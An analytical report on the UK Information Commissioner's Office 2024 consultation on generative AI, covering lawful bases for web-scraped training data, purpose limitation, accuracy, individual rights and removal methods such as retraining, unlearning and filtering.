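# The UK Information Commissioner's Office consultation on generative AI and data protection law

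## The law, the regulator and how the consultation was run

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the United Kingdom's regulator for data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. Between January and September 2024 it consulted the public on how that law applies to generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, audio, video or computer code. Developers train these models on huge collections of material, much of it copied from the open web. The collections include information about people who have never dealt with the developer and usually don't know it has their information. The consultation had five chapters, or "calls for evidence", each of which stated a provisional position on one legal problem and asked for replies. The ICO (2024) responded to them in a single document in December 2024.

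The main statutes are the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which Britain kept from European Union law after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018. The ICO's launch notice of 15 January 2024, *Information Commissioner’s Office launches consultation series on generative AI* (2024), lists criminal prosecution, non-criminal enforcement and audit among the regulator's powers. An organisation that breaches the law's basic principles can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the ICO's *A guide to the data protection principles*. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions and powers, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

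### What the law covers and what it demands

Data protection law applies only to personal data, but the definition is wide. According to the ICO's guide for organisations, *What is personal information*, it covers any information that relates to a living person who can be identified from it, either directly or in combination with other information. A name is the most common identifier, but an identification number, a location, an IP address or a cookie may also identify someone. Information "relates to" a person if it concerns them in some way, which depends on its content, the purpose of using it and its likely effect on them. False statements about an identifiable person also count, which matters for chatbots because they can make up facts about real people. Data is still personal if names are replaced with codes, but the law does not apply once it is truly anonymous, and a slight hypothetical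 chance that somebody could work out an identity does not necessarily make it personal data. "Processing" is defined just as widely and means doing anything with the data, including collecting it, storing it, training a model on it or publishing it.

The UK GDPR, still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out seven principles for processing personal data in Article 5. The consultation covered four subjects from that list (lawfulness, purpose limitation, accuracy and accountability), as well as people's rights over their own data.

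The ICO's *Generative AI first call for evidence* sets out two parts to lawfulness. The organisation must not break any other law in the process, such as copyright or contract law, and it must have a lawful basis. Article 6 lists six: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and "legitimate interests". The argument over scraped training data centred on legitimate interests, which an organisation can use only if it passes a three-part test of purpose, necessity and balance.

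Purpose limitation means that an organisation must decide why it wants the data before it starts, be open about the reason, and not reuse the data later for something incompatible. This is awkward for a developer of a general-purpose model, because customers will use the model in ways nobody has yet thought of. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* acknowledges that purposes are harder to define precisely at data collection than at deployment.

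In data protection law, accuracy is a duty to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify data that is wrong. Engineers use the same word for how often a system gets the right answer. The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence* calls this "statistical accuracy" to distinguish it from the legal duty.

People also have rights they can exercise themselves. The ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* lists the right to know whether an organisation is processing their data, to get a copy of it, to have errors corrected, and not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In some circumstances people can also have their data deleted, or restrict or stop its use. The other rights depend on the right to know, because people cannot send a request to a company if they do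 not know it has their data.

Accountability requires organisations to comply with data protection law and to be able to demonstrate that they do. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* defines three roles that determine who has to do this. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, joint controllers decide this together, and a processor acts only on a controller's instructions. Generative AI often involves a developer, which builds the model, and a separate deployer, which uses it, but these do not correspond exactly to the legal roles.

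### Where personal data enters a model

The ICO described the life of a model as a sequence of collecting training data, pre-processing it, training a base model, fine-tuning that model for a particular context, and deploying it. User feedback then goes into further training, and some of the later steps can repeat or happen in a different order.

Most of the personal data comes in at collection. In web scraping, software crawls through web pages, then copies and stores what it finds. Developers scrape the web themselves, obtain scraped data from another organisation, or both. The ICO noted that people post personal data about themselves on blogs, social media, forums, product reviews and personal websites, but that the web also holds material others have posted or leaked about them. Pre-processing does not necessarily add anyone new to the dataset, but sorting and cleaning the data still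 legally counts as processing. The model learns from all of this data in base training, and one dispute in the consultation was whether the finished model itself contains personal data.

Fine-tuning involves different people. In an ICO example, a bank might give its customers' data to a developer to make the model work better in financial services. Fine-tuning data also includes human feedback, where people rate or correct a model's answers, and benchmarking data for testing the model.

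Once a model is deployed, users type personal details about themselves or others into their prompts, and the model's answers may also contain personal data. A developer may keep the prompts for later training. Other data flows depend on the product, and the ICO mentioned plug-ins that exchange data with outside services such as a travel booking site, systems that search the web to improve an answer, and AI agents that plan and act autonomously. It called this wider network of activities and organisations the "supply chain".

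### Why the ICO consulted

The ICO first addressed the subject in a blog post of 3 April 2023, the ICO's *Generative AI* (2023). Almost two thousand academics and technology experts had just signed a letter calling for a six-month moratorium, and the post put eight questions to anyone developing or using generative AI with personal data:

- What is your lawful basis?
- Are you a controller, a joint controller or a processor?
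- Have you prepared a data protection impact assessment, the assessment of risks that must come before processing starts?
- How will you ensure transparency?
- How will you mitigate security risks?
- How will you limit unnecessary processing?
- How will you comply with requests from people exercising their rights?
- Will you use the system to make solely automated decisions?

The post confidently stated that the technology was novel but the principles were unchanged, and that organisations had "a clear roadmap" for innovating within them.

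Nine months later the ICO was more willing to admit that the roadmap had gaps. Introducing the series, the ICO (2024) said its work with innovators had found several areas where organisations wanted more clarity. It added that generative models raise new questions because people develop and deploy them differently from simpler models that classify or predict. It named four questions: which lawful basis suits training, how purpose limitation works across development and deployment, what the accuracy principle requires, and what complying with people's rights involves.

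The two lists only partly overlap. The eight questions of 2023 did not include accuracy, and they mentioned purpose only as a test of which data was unnecessary. They did include the division of responsibility between developers and deployers, which was not among the four topics of January 2024. That topic became the fifth chapter, which the ICO presented as a reply to a recommendation in Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review for guidance on accountability when companies buy AI as a service.

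### Timetable and legal status

The ICO planned to launch the whole series in the first half of 2024, but the last chapter was delayed until August. The first two chapters were open for more than six weeks each, and the other three for about four.

| Chapter | Opened (2024) | Closed (2024) | Organisations' replies | Public replies | Largest sector | Survey replies that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
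| 1. Lawful basis for web scraping | 15 January | 1 March | 77 | 16 | Creative industries (18) | 19 of 31 |
| 2. Purpose limitation | 26 February | 12 April | 46 | 1 | Creative industries (14) | 12 of 16 |
| 3. Accuracy | 12 April | 10 May | 25 | 1 | Creative industries (8) | 4 of 9 |
| 4. Individual rights | 13 May | 10 June | 28 | 3 | Creative industries (11) | 3 of 6 |
| 5. Controllership | 20 August | 18 September | 16 | 1 | Technology (5) | 5 of 7 |

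The closing dates and the first chapter's opening date come from the ICO. The third chapter's opening date comes from the ICO's *Information Commissioner’s Office seeks views on accuracy of generative AI models* (2024). The ICO gave only the month for the other three openings. Their exact days come from Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, and may be off by a day or more (*Closed Consultation on purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, *Opened consultation on ICO inquiry into engineering individual rights into generative AI* and *Opened consultation on ICO inquiry into allocating controllership across the generative AI*).

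Every chapter opened with the same warning that it set out the ICO's "emerging thinking" and did not indicate that any particular form of processing was legally compliant. The first chapter found that legitimate interests can support training on scraped data, but this did not confirm that any particular developer's training was lawful. The December 2024 response has more weight, since the ICO described it as giving "clear views" on specific issues after consultation, but it is still a regulator's reading of the law rather than legislation or a decision in a case. It also does not cover everything the ICO expects of AI developers, most of which is in its general guidance on AI and data protection. The ICO promised to update that guidance and noted that a bill then before Parliament might affect its positions.

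### Who answered, and how much their answers can bear

The headline figure is 192 organisations and 22 members of the public. But 192 is the sum of the five chapter totals, so an organisation that replied to every chapter seems to count five times, and the number of distinct organisations is almost certainly lower. The ICO wrote of "192 responses from organisations" in one place and "192 organisations" in another. The figures for the first chapter are also inconsistent, since 77 organisations and 16 individuals make 93, while 31 survey replies and 47 emails make 78.

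The creative industries sent 51 of the 176 organisational replies to the first four chapters, more than any other sector in each. They sent only one reply to the fifth, on controllership, where technology firms were the largest group. Civil society organisations were among the best-represented sectors only on individual rights, with three replies. The ICO partly made up for this imbalance with three roundtables, convened by the British Screen Forum for the creative sector, the Ada Lovelace Institute for civil society, and the trade association TechUK for technology firms. The ICO also held a workshop with its French counterpart, the CNIL.

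For each chapter, the ICO reported what share of respondents agreed with its analysis: 61%, 75%, 44%, 50% and 71%. These percentages cover only the survey forms, where 43 of 69 replies across all five surveys agreed. Another 125 replies came by email, and the ICO did not report how many of those agreed. On individual rights, one respondent changing their answer would have moved the rate by 17 points. On accuracy, the ICO welcomed "overall support", although four respondents agreed and another four were unsure. None of these figures can represent the views of a sector, let alone the public. The arguments and technical explanations in the replies are stronger material, since many replies were, by the ICO's account, highly detailed.

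The consultation produced even less evidence on costs and benefits, with roughly 100 respondents answering at least one question about impact. Asked what the proposals would mean for their own organisation, 35 expected both costs and benefits, 15 only benefits, nine only costs and 13 neither, while 16 were unsure. Respondents most often cited regulatory certainty as a benefit (39), followed by public trust in generative AI (30). The most commonly cited cost was the time needed to understand and implement the ICO's approach (20).

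Most respondents to these questions only ticked a box. About 50 answered them in the first chapter, and ten of those elaborated. In the second, two of 17 did, and none could quantify the effects. The ICO called the overall balance inconclusive and made no major change because of it. It suggested that low engagement could imply limited concern, which is a generous reading, since respondents who had no figures to offer would also have said little.

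### Mistakes about what the law covers

The replies showed the ICO how some developers understood their obligations. The ICO opened its December 2024 response by correcting several misconceptions, three of which concern whether the law applies at all.

Many developers had argued that they did not set out to process personal data and that any they collected was incidental. The ICO rejected this outright, because information that relates to an identifiable person is personal data whatever the collector intended. Intention is also irrelevant to whether information is special category data (sensitive data such as health or political opinions), with a narrow exception for cases where someone could infer a sensitive fact but nobody intends to.

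Other organisations had based their compliance on "personally identifiable information", a term familiar from American privacy practice. The ICO objected that personal data is a broader category with its own legal definition. For instance, even after a developer strips names, phone numbers and email addresses from scraped pages, a forum post that mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job can still identify one person and so remain personal data. The ICO added that organisations must not let this confusion lead them to misdescribe their processing to others.

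Some respondents argued that data protection law should not complicate the development of generative AI. The ICO replied that the law has no exemption for AI, so an organisation that processes personal data has to comply. It advised organisations unsure of their position to work through the compliance questions before they start processing.

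## Web-scraped training data and the purpose of training: the chapters of January and February 2024 and their outcome

In its January 2024 chapter, the ICO asked which of the six lawful bases could cover a developer that trains a model on personal data scraped from the web. It thought five of them were unlikely to be available, gave no reasons, and spent the rest of the chapter on legitimate interests. The British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association (BILETA, 2024) thought the analysis was good overall, but said the ICO needed to consider the other bases before concluding that legitimate interests was the only option. The Law Society's *Call for evidence response* agreed that the other bases were unlikely to apply.

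### Why the other five bases fail

The ICO gave its reasons in December, in the part of its response titled *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*. Three of the lawful bases are easy to rule out, because people whose data is scraped have no contract with the scraper, no law requires anyone to scrape, and training a model does not protect anyone's life.

An organisation can rely on the public task basis only when the law sets out the activity or the activity is part of the organisation's official role. In its *Written Evidence Submission on the Lawful Basis for Web Scraping* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted this basis for public-sector AI, such as a model for the justice system that learns from case law published online. The ICO replied that public task was unavailable to commercial developers and "highly unlikely" to apply even to public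 ones.

The creative industries often proposed consent. The ICO gave three reasons against it:

- The developer has no direct relationship with the people in the data.
- When those people first gave out their data, they could not have anticipated this use.
- They could not easily withdraw consent later, because removing their data may mean retraining the model at great expense.

It added that creators may be in too weak a position to consent freely, and that permission under copyright law is separate from consent under data protection law. Many creators would accept that scrapers do not have valid consent, but they dispute whether a developer may go ahead without it.

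The law firm Cripps argued that no existing lawful basis was adequate, and that calling scraping a legitimate interest would devalue that basis for everyone else. One of its solutions was a new lawful basis for generative AI. Cripps conceded that this might resemble the legitimate interests test without its third part, the balancing test, which takes account of the interests of the people whose data is used.

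### The purpose test and the search-engine comparison

To rely on legitimate interests, a developer must first identify the interest it is pursuing. The ICO wanted this interest to be specific and based on what the developer can know when it collects the data. It accepted that commercial gain can qualify. A developer may also cite a benefit to society, but it must then monitor and control how people use the model so that it can show the benefit is real.

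Several respondents argued that all generative AI is innovative and that any innovation benefits society. In *Taking full advantage of generative AI benefits* (2024), the trade association techUK put the potential gain to the UK economy at up to £120 billion a year. That figure covers the whole technology, but a developer has to justify its own processing. Civil society and creative respondents doubted that social benefit was a valid interest, given the harm to people who cannot exercise their rights.

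In December the ICO rejected the idea that innovation is automatically beneficial, pointing to harmful deepfakes. The purpose test is still fairly easy to pass, because the ICO allows interests that are generic, trivial or controversial. But it warned that a developer relying on such an interest is less likely to pass the balancing test or to override a person's objection.

The Center for Data Innovation wanted the ICO to accept training a model as a sufficient purpose. It argued that search engines also scrape the web without knowing what their users will look for, and that the ICO does not stop them. A few other respondents similarly relied on court decisions about search engines.

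The ICO warned developers not to assume that those decisions apply to generative AI, though it wrote only that their logic "may not be applicable". It said that search engines index and rank information to make it available, while generative AI combines it into something new. It also said that search engines let people have results about them delisted, while AI developers' current practices make it hard to do anything similar. The point about delisting is stronger because it concerns what people can do about the processing. It is less obvious why composing new text should make the original crawling less acceptable.

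### Copyright

Many respondents from the creative industries argued that scraping their work infringes copyright, and that the processing is therefore also unlawful under data protection law. The law firm Shoosmiths quoted the ICO's guidance that nothing unlawful can be a legitimate interest, which would mean that a developer infringing copyright fails the purpose test, the first of the three tests. OpenUK (2024), which represents open technology businesses, wanted the ICO to consider only lawfulness under data protection law.

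The ICO agreed with the creators on the principle, but it refused to decide whether any scraping breaches intellectual property law because that is outside its remit. It also noted that data protection law covers creative work only if someone can be identified from it.

This left the question to the courts, but the main British case did not settle it. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but during the trial it dropped its claim about training. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty admitted it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. According to a case note on Mondaq, the judge later had the order state that the court had not ruled on that claim.

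The government proposed letting developers mine copyright works for training unless the owners opt out. In *The Information Commissioner's response to the UK Government's consultation on copyright* (2025), the ICO asked the government to make clear that such an exception would not by itself provide a lawful basis for using personal data. The ICO gave the example of a wedding photographer, who may own the copyright in the pictures but still has data protection duties to the guests in them.

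### The necessity test and licensed data

The next question is whether the developer needs to scrape at all. In January the ICO understood that most generative AI training required the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides, and it saw little evidence that smaller, proprietary databases would be enough. It invited views on this.

Developers agreed, and added that large and varied datasets improve models' performance and help to avoid bias. The Center for Data Innovation dismissed synthetic data (computer-generated data that stands in for real data) as a substitute, because the models that produce it must first train on real data.

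Respondents from the creative industries replied that developers could license data from publishers. ALPSP (2024), a trade association for non-profit scholarly publishers, disputed the claim that only extremely large datasets work. It cited a study in *Nature Communications* suggesting that quality may matter more than quantity, and reported that many of its members were already licensing limited content libraries for AI training. In its reply to the first chapter, the British Copyright Council argued that scraping without consent fails the necessity test because developers can ask for it.

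The ICO changed its position most on whether web scraping is necessary to train generative AI. It concluded in December that necessity was "not a settled issue", and that there are other ways to collect data, such as publishers gathering it directly from people and licensing it transparently. A developer that wants to scrape must now explain why it cannot use a different source.

The law firm Cooley found it unclear why the ICO thought the small, new market in licensed data could supply the latest models. The objection has some merit, because evidence that publishers sell data for training does not show that there is enough of it to train a large general-purpose model, and the ICO published no evidence that there is. However, the ICO put the burden of proof on developers, who have to demonstrate necessity anyway, and it did not quite claim that licensed data would be enough.

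The outcome also depends heavily on how the developer describes its purpose. A company building a tool to summarise medical research would probably struggle to explain why it needs strangers' social media posts. A company that wants a model able to discuss almost anything has a better case for scraping, but its much vaguer purpose counts against it in the balancing test.

### The balancing test, with one model released three ways

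Finally, the developer has to weigh its interest against the interests, rights and freedoms of the people whose data it uses. The ICO divided the possible harms into "upstream" harms from collecting the data and "downstream" harms from using the model. People lose control of their data because they do not know that anyone has collected it. Once the model is in use, it might make up damaging claims about someone or help a criminal write a phishing email tailored to them.

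Suppose a developer scrapes public forums, trains a model on the posts, and claims that the model will benefit society by helping people understand legal documents. The upstream harm is the same however the developer releases the model, but the method of release affects how far the developer can prevent downstream harm and whether it can show that anyone receives the promised benefit.

If the developer runs the model as its own chatbot, the ICO expects it to have complete control. The developer can check whether people really use the chatbot for legal documents, assess the risks before and after launch, and block answers that make claims about private individuals.

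The developer might instead offer the model through an API, an interface through which another company's software sends queries to the model. The customer never receives a copy, so the developer can still filter answers, refuse risky queries and monitor use. It can also restrict use by contract. But the customer now designs the product, and the developer has to make sure the product still serves the interest it claimed when training the model.

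If the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), customers can run their own copies. One customer might build a legal helper and another a phishing tool, and the developer may never know. The developer would then find it hard to show that the benefit is real or that it has limited the harm. Contract terms may help, but the developer would need evidence that customers comply with them.

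OpenUK called this approach anti-open source. An open-source licence must let anyone use the software for any purpose, so a developer that adds restrictions is no longer releasing open source. OpenUK concluded that the ICO would make all such licensing unlawful, and it wanted regulation to apply when a business decides how to use a model. The conclusion goes too far, because the ICO never made downstream controls an absolute condition. Regulating users would also do nothing about the upstream harm. But OpenUK did identify a real problem, because a developer that gives its model away without restrictions can't use the ICO's main suggestions for passing the test.

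The Center for Data Innovation argued that open release was no riskier than an API because nobody can access the training data through a finished model. The ICO replied in December that models may embed training data in a form that people can retrieve, and that this may matter especially for "open-access" models, its new term for what it had called "open-source" in January. It acknowledged that more research is needed to find out when this happens.

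### What people expect, and what a crawler cannot sort

The balancing test also depends on what people reasonably expect. The Center for Data Innovation argued that anyone who deliberately puts data online should expect some processing, and that public availability should "automatically satisfy the balancing test". It wanted to hold people responsible if they wrongly posted someone else's data. It also noted that nearly 20% of the top 1,000 websites were already blocking AI crawlers.

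Website owners usually do this with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. OpenUK, which also relied on such measures, acknowledged that they work only if the crawler cooperates. The measures also give control to the website's owner, who may not be the person the data is about.

Glenster (2024) took the opposite view in *The Lawful Basis for Web Scraping to Train Generative AI Models*, written for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. Glenster argued that people are unlikely to expect large-scale scraping for AI training, and that if they consented to a website publishing their data, the website cannot let them withdraw that consent for a scraper's copy. Glenster also cited a €220,000 fine that the Polish regulator imposed in 2019 on a company that had scraped 7.6 million public records and informed people only through a notice on its website.

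The ICO agreed with Glenster about what people reasonably expect. It wrote that "common practice" does not make processing something people reasonably expect, particularly where a developer trains on data that someone provided years earlier for another purpose, without that person's knowledge.

Glenster's most serious objection concerned special category data. A crawler does not distinguish between a post about someone's depression and a post about their car. Article 9 of the UK GDPR requires an extra condition for processing the post about depression, and Glenster argued that only explicit consent could satisfy it. Cripps doubted that filters would solve the problem, because whether data is sensitive can depend on context and tone. Civil society respondents found it hard to see how developers could ever meet an Article 9 condition.

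One of the other conditions covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, which might include a patient's own blog but not a neighbour's post about the patient. Social benefit in the balancing test cannot make up for a missing Article 9 condition, so a developer could pass every other step and still fail for lack of one. The ICO had not focused on this problem in January, and in December it reported only that it was scrutinising developers' use of special category data.

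### An available basis that developers may not meet

The ICO listed its position on scraping as updated in its summary, but wrote in the chapter itself that the position "largely remains the same". Both descriptions are defensible, because legitimate interests was still the only available lawful basis, but developers now had to justify scraping data rather than getting it from other sources, and the ICO had become much more doubtful that they would pass the balancing test.

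Poor transparency was the main reason for that doubt. All respondents recognised the importance of transparency, and one civil society organisation proposed a public registry of AI systems. Yet the ICO was aware that "many controllers" using scraped data were not meeting even their basic duty to inform people. A developer whose poor transparency keeps people from exercising their rights is likely to struggle with the balancing test. The ICO expected developers to improve their transparency significantly, for example by giving people and publishers accessible, specific information about what personal data they had collected.

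Other safeguards did little to reassure the ICO. Respondents suggested many technical measures, but beyond theoretical and proof-of-concept ideas, the ICO received too little verifiable evidence to judge whether the measures work. Some developers pointed to licences and terms of use. The ICO would count these as safeguards only if they contain data protection requirements and the developer ensures users meet them. Ensuring this is hardest when users can download the model's weights. The ICO also told developers to consider effects on people's income because, for example, a fashion model could lose work to an AI-generated copy of herself.

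The ICO reported widespread breaches of a basic duty without identifying anyone responsible, which is an odd position for a regulator. It also didn't say whether any particular model passes the legitimate interests test. In its defence, the test depends on the facts of each case, and the ICO was running a consultation, not an investigation. But it did not tell developers how much transparency would be enough, or the public whether the products they were already using had been built lawfully.

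Even with better notices, people who object to the processing may find it hard to have their objections acted on. The ICO ruled out consent partly because a developer could not honour a withdrawal without costly retraining, and an objection may face the same obstacle. Telling people more therefore helps only if the developer can act on their requests.

### Separate purposes for collecting, training and building

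The February chapter covered purpose limitation. The ICO wanted a purpose detailed enough to be clear to the developer, the people in the training data, the people whose data the finished product uses, and the ICO itself.

The ICO identified three separate purposes in the life of a model: compiling a collection of scraped data, developing a model from it, and building an application on the model. The same language model might help one company answer customer emails and another draft contracts. The email company may need its customers' messages, which the contract company has no use for. Unless organisations keep the purposes separate, they cannot check whether each stage needs the data it uses, has a lawful basis, and matches what they have told people.

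Separating purposes matters even more when one organisation passes data to another. The British Copyright Council's *ICO consultation on Purpose limitation in the Generative AI lifecycle* described a non-commercial organisation that scrapes the web and sells its dataset to commercial developers, and argued that each buyer needs a new purpose and must reassess its lawful basis. Most respondents supported separate purposes, but technology trade bodies warned that a rigid division could stifle innovation because, in practice, developers keep training models after release.

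Developers also reuse data, since good training sets are expensive to assemble. Before training a second model on the same data, a developer must assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the one it collected the data for. A key factor is what people reasonably expected when the processing began. If the purposes are incompatible, the developer must establish a new purpose. The ICO thought this would be easier for organisations that deal directly with the people concerned. It suggested that others could use public messaging campaigns, prominent privacy information, and safeguards such as anonymisation.

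The Center for Data Innovation's *Written Evidence Submission on the Purpose Limitation in the Generative AI Lifecycle* (2024) called this suggestion unclear and unrealistic, especially for open-source developers with few resources, and asked whether a page like OpenAI's published FAQ would be enough. Shoosmiths worried that readers would think a publicity campaign met all their transparency duties. The ICO answered neither point in its December reply on purpose limitation.

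### Whether a general-purpose model can have a specific purpose

The larger dispute was over the training stage. The Center for Data Innovation argued that nobody can know all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so the ICO should accept "training a large language model" as a sufficient purpose and apply the purpose limitation principle in full only when someone adapts the model for a known use. An online retailer that fine-tunes a model on its customer chats, for example, knows its purpose and can tell its customers. For the earlier stage, the Center proposed assuming consent whenever a developer scrapes public pages and respects opt-outs. This would not work under existing law, because consent requires a clear affirmative act.

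Holman, a partner at Cripps, agreed that the "old (twentieth century)" way of applying the principle could not work for generative AI. Holman's more modest remedy was that organisations should explain clearly what their systems can do, or what effect they may have in a particular context, so that an ordinary person can check and in theory object. This is close to the ICO's view that defining a purpose at the start involves considering the model's functionality and the types of deployment it could lead to.

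Many civil society and creative respondents objected that "developing a model" was too broad a purpose unless the developer made the model's uses clearer. Some civil society groups thought it impossible to define a specific purpose at the training stage. The Center for Data Innovation agreed, but concluded that the rule requiring a specific purpose should be relaxed to accommodate the technology, while the civil society groups concluded that developers who cannot state such a purpose cannot comply with the rule.

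Some financial firms worried that a purpose fixed by the developer would limit what they could later do with a model. Trade bodies feared that stating a detailed purpose would reveal product plans to competitors, and techUK suggested more general explanations where details were commercially sensitive.

The ICO kept its position. It had warned in February that developers relying on a purpose as broad as developing a generative AI model would probably struggle to explain what processing it covered. On trade secrets, it replied that a meaningful explanation need not include source code or proprietary algorithms. Respondents on all sides had asked for examples of a sufficiently specific purpose for training, but the ICO promised only to consider this for its next guidance. Developers therefore knew that "developing a model" was probably too vague but had no approved wording to use instead. The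 lack of examples also weakens the legitimate interests test, because a developer must define its purpose before it can show that scraping is necessary for it.

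## Accuracy, individual rights and shared responsibility: the chapters of April to August 2024 and their outcome

The April chapter covered accuracy. How accurate personal data must be also depends on what an organisation uses it for, so a developer that cannot say what its model is for will struggle to say how accurate the model must be.

### Game storylines and customer complaints

The law does not require all personal data to be true or current. An archive may keep outdated records, and an opinion may be factually wrong. In the ICO's examples for generative AI, a model that helps game designers think up storylines does not necessarily need accurate outputs, even if it attaches invented facts to real people, but a model that summarises customer complaints does. Its summary must reflect the documents well (statistical accuracy), and the information about the customer must be correct (accuracy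 in the legal sense).

A tool can perform well and still produce inaccurate personal data. If a complaint file wrongly records that a customer owes money, a faithful summary repeats the error. A tool that gets 99 summaries in 100 right may still produce a false statement about the hundredth customer.

The ICO wanted a model to be more accurate the more an organisation uses it to make decisions about people, or the more users rely on it for information rather than inspiration. It said developers should prevent such uses of an inaccurate model, for example through contract terms or by analysing how customers use the API. They should also assess and communicate the risk of "hallucinations", the incorrect and unexpected outputs that models can produce because they work with probabilities. For consumer products, the ICO suggested labelling outputs as AI-generated or not factually accurate, showing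 confidence scores, and monitoring what people use the product for.

Respondents from technology, finance and the creative industries generally agreed that purpose determines the accuracy required. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agreed in its *Written Evidence Submission on the Accuracy of Training Data and Model Outputs* (2024), but doubted that an accuracy figure would help users. It cited a model that classified tumours with 91% accuracy yet found only one of the nine malignant ones. The same problem applies to chatbots, since a model with a low overall error rate may still often invent allegations about private individuals.

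The British Copyright Council's *ICO consultation on Accuracy of training data and model outputs* (2024) raised a different complaint on behalf of performers, warning that AI applications can manipulate an artist's voice or image to produce soundalike performances or imply a false endorsement. The ICO had relaxed the accuracy standard for creative purposes, and its game example allows invented facts about real people. The ICO acknowledged the concern in December but mostly pointed to other laws, including the Online Safety Act, copyright and criminal law.

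### Training data without a ground truth

The ICO expected developers to know whether their training data consists of accurate and current facts, historical information, inferences, opinions or AI-generated material, and to document how the data's accuracy affects the outputs. It also asked how developers could reconcile the accuracy principle with giving more weight to social media posts that attract more engagement.

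Several respondents, including a large developer, said that checking the facts was impossible because there is no "ground truth" to measure them against. For a news article, a developer would have to compare its copy with the original and then check that the original was accurate. They added that training only on accurate personal data would make the data less diverse and the models worse.

The ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* accepted that there are limits to validating ground truth, but said inaccurate training data and inaccurate outputs are still linked. It said accurate data will not stop hallucinations but can "constrain the margin of error", though it did not say by how much. This reply is more convincing if the duty is to understand what a dataset contains rather than to verify every statement in it. For example, a developer can know that a tenth of its text comes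 from gossip forums, and warn its customers, without checking whether the gossip is true.

The Center for Data Innovation argued that developers could document the effect of inaccurate data only to a limited extent, because researchers could not yet explain how a model turns particular inputs into particular outputs. The ICO did not answer this point directly.

The ICO also did not settle who is mainly responsible for accuracy. Developers claimed that deployers and end users are, because they define the purpose. A financial services respondent argued that developers remain primarily accountable for the quality of outputs even if they cannot foresee every use. The ICO called for clear communication between developers, deployers and end users. One law firm had warned that developers might put less effort into making models accurate if communication and disclaimers were enough, and the ICO's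 answer does little to remove that incentive.

European regulators were blunter. Their ChatGPT taskforce stated in May 2024 that a controller is not relieved of the duty of accuracy because inaccurate outputs are technically difficult to prevent, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. Telling users that outputs are probabilistic is relevant to compliance but does not replace accuracy.

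Some legal scholars think accuracy is too narrow a concern. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026) counts misleading and oversimplified outputs as hallucinations, along with fabricated ones. This definition exposes a gap in the ICO's approach, because a chatbot can give a badly misleading picture of someone using only true statements.

### Where a person's data sits

The May chapter covered people's rights over their data. In one of the ICO's examples, someone wrote a post in 2020 about a visit to their doctor, and a developer scraped it in 2024 to train a model. The patient might find out and contact the developer.

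For training data, an access request means finding the post and supplying a copy. Rectification means correcting the post, erasure means deleting it, and a successful objection means no longer using it. This is laborious in a dataset of billions of pages, but there is a record to look for.

Fine-tuning data is often easier to search. For example, a bank that supplies customer records to a developer knows who its customers are, although someone also has to deal with the developer's copy. Individual rights also cover prompts and outputs. If a chatbot falsely tells people that someone has an illness, deleting one conversation achieves little, because the model may repeat the claim to the next user.

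The model itself is the hardest case, because its weights contain no entry for the patient that an engineer could look up. The ICO wrote that models still retain "imprints" of their training data and sometimes output memorised passages. It gave organisations one month to deal with an objection or a request for rectification, or three if they need an extension.

Some developers denied that their models "store" personal data. In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), the ICO replied that its guidance had recognised since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data. It based that guidance on model inversion attacks, which reconstruct information about people from a model, and membership inference attacks, which reveal whether someone's data was used in training. The ICO still wanted more research on generative models, so its 2024 position was that a model can contain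 personal data, not that every model does.

In May the ICO had simply included the model among the things that rights cover. In December it required organisations to fulfil requests for the trained model "if a model contains personal data". A developer can therefore dispute that it has to fulfil these requests by arguing that its model contains no personal data.

### Deleting, retraining, unlearning and filtering

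There are four main ways to act on a request to remove data, and none is both complete and practical.

| Method | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the dataset | Keeps the data out of later training | The existing model keeps what it learned |
| Retraining | Builds a new model without the data | Developers call it impractical or technically infeasible |
| Machine unlearning | Adjusts the model to remove the data's influence | Current techniques do not scale to large models |
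| Input and output filters | Detect and change certain prompts or answers | The data stays in the model, and users may get around the filter |

Developers and industry groups preferred filters and wanted to handle rectification and erasure in the application rather than in the model. One large developer argued that deployers should be mainly responsible.

The campaign group Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* concluded that the major models cannot uphold people's rights, and that innovation does not justify permitting technology designed that way. Civil society respondents told the ICO that developers must retrain non-compliant models on compliant data. They accepted that new technology may need new ways of honouring rights, but rejected untested ones. They also doubted that filters would work, because users can write prompts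 that bypass a model's restrictions, a practice known as "jailbreaking".

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a policy group at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, took nearly the opposite view. CIPL's *Engineering Individual Rights into Generative AI Models* (2024) compared generative AI with blockchains, where records are permanent by design. The French regulator has acknowledged that erasing data from a blockchain is technically impossible, and recommends technical measures to reduce the problem. CIPL inferred that privacy rights can adapt to a technology's limits. The comparison can also be used against CIPL's position, because someone who knows that a system cannot delete anything can decide not to put personal data in it.

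CIPL was more useful on unlearning. It explained that the methods are expensive and may damage a model's performance, especially if the deleted data strongly influenced what the model learned. Unlearning can also be done to different degrees, so CIPL asked the ICO to say how much would satisfy an erasure request, but the ICO did not set a standard.

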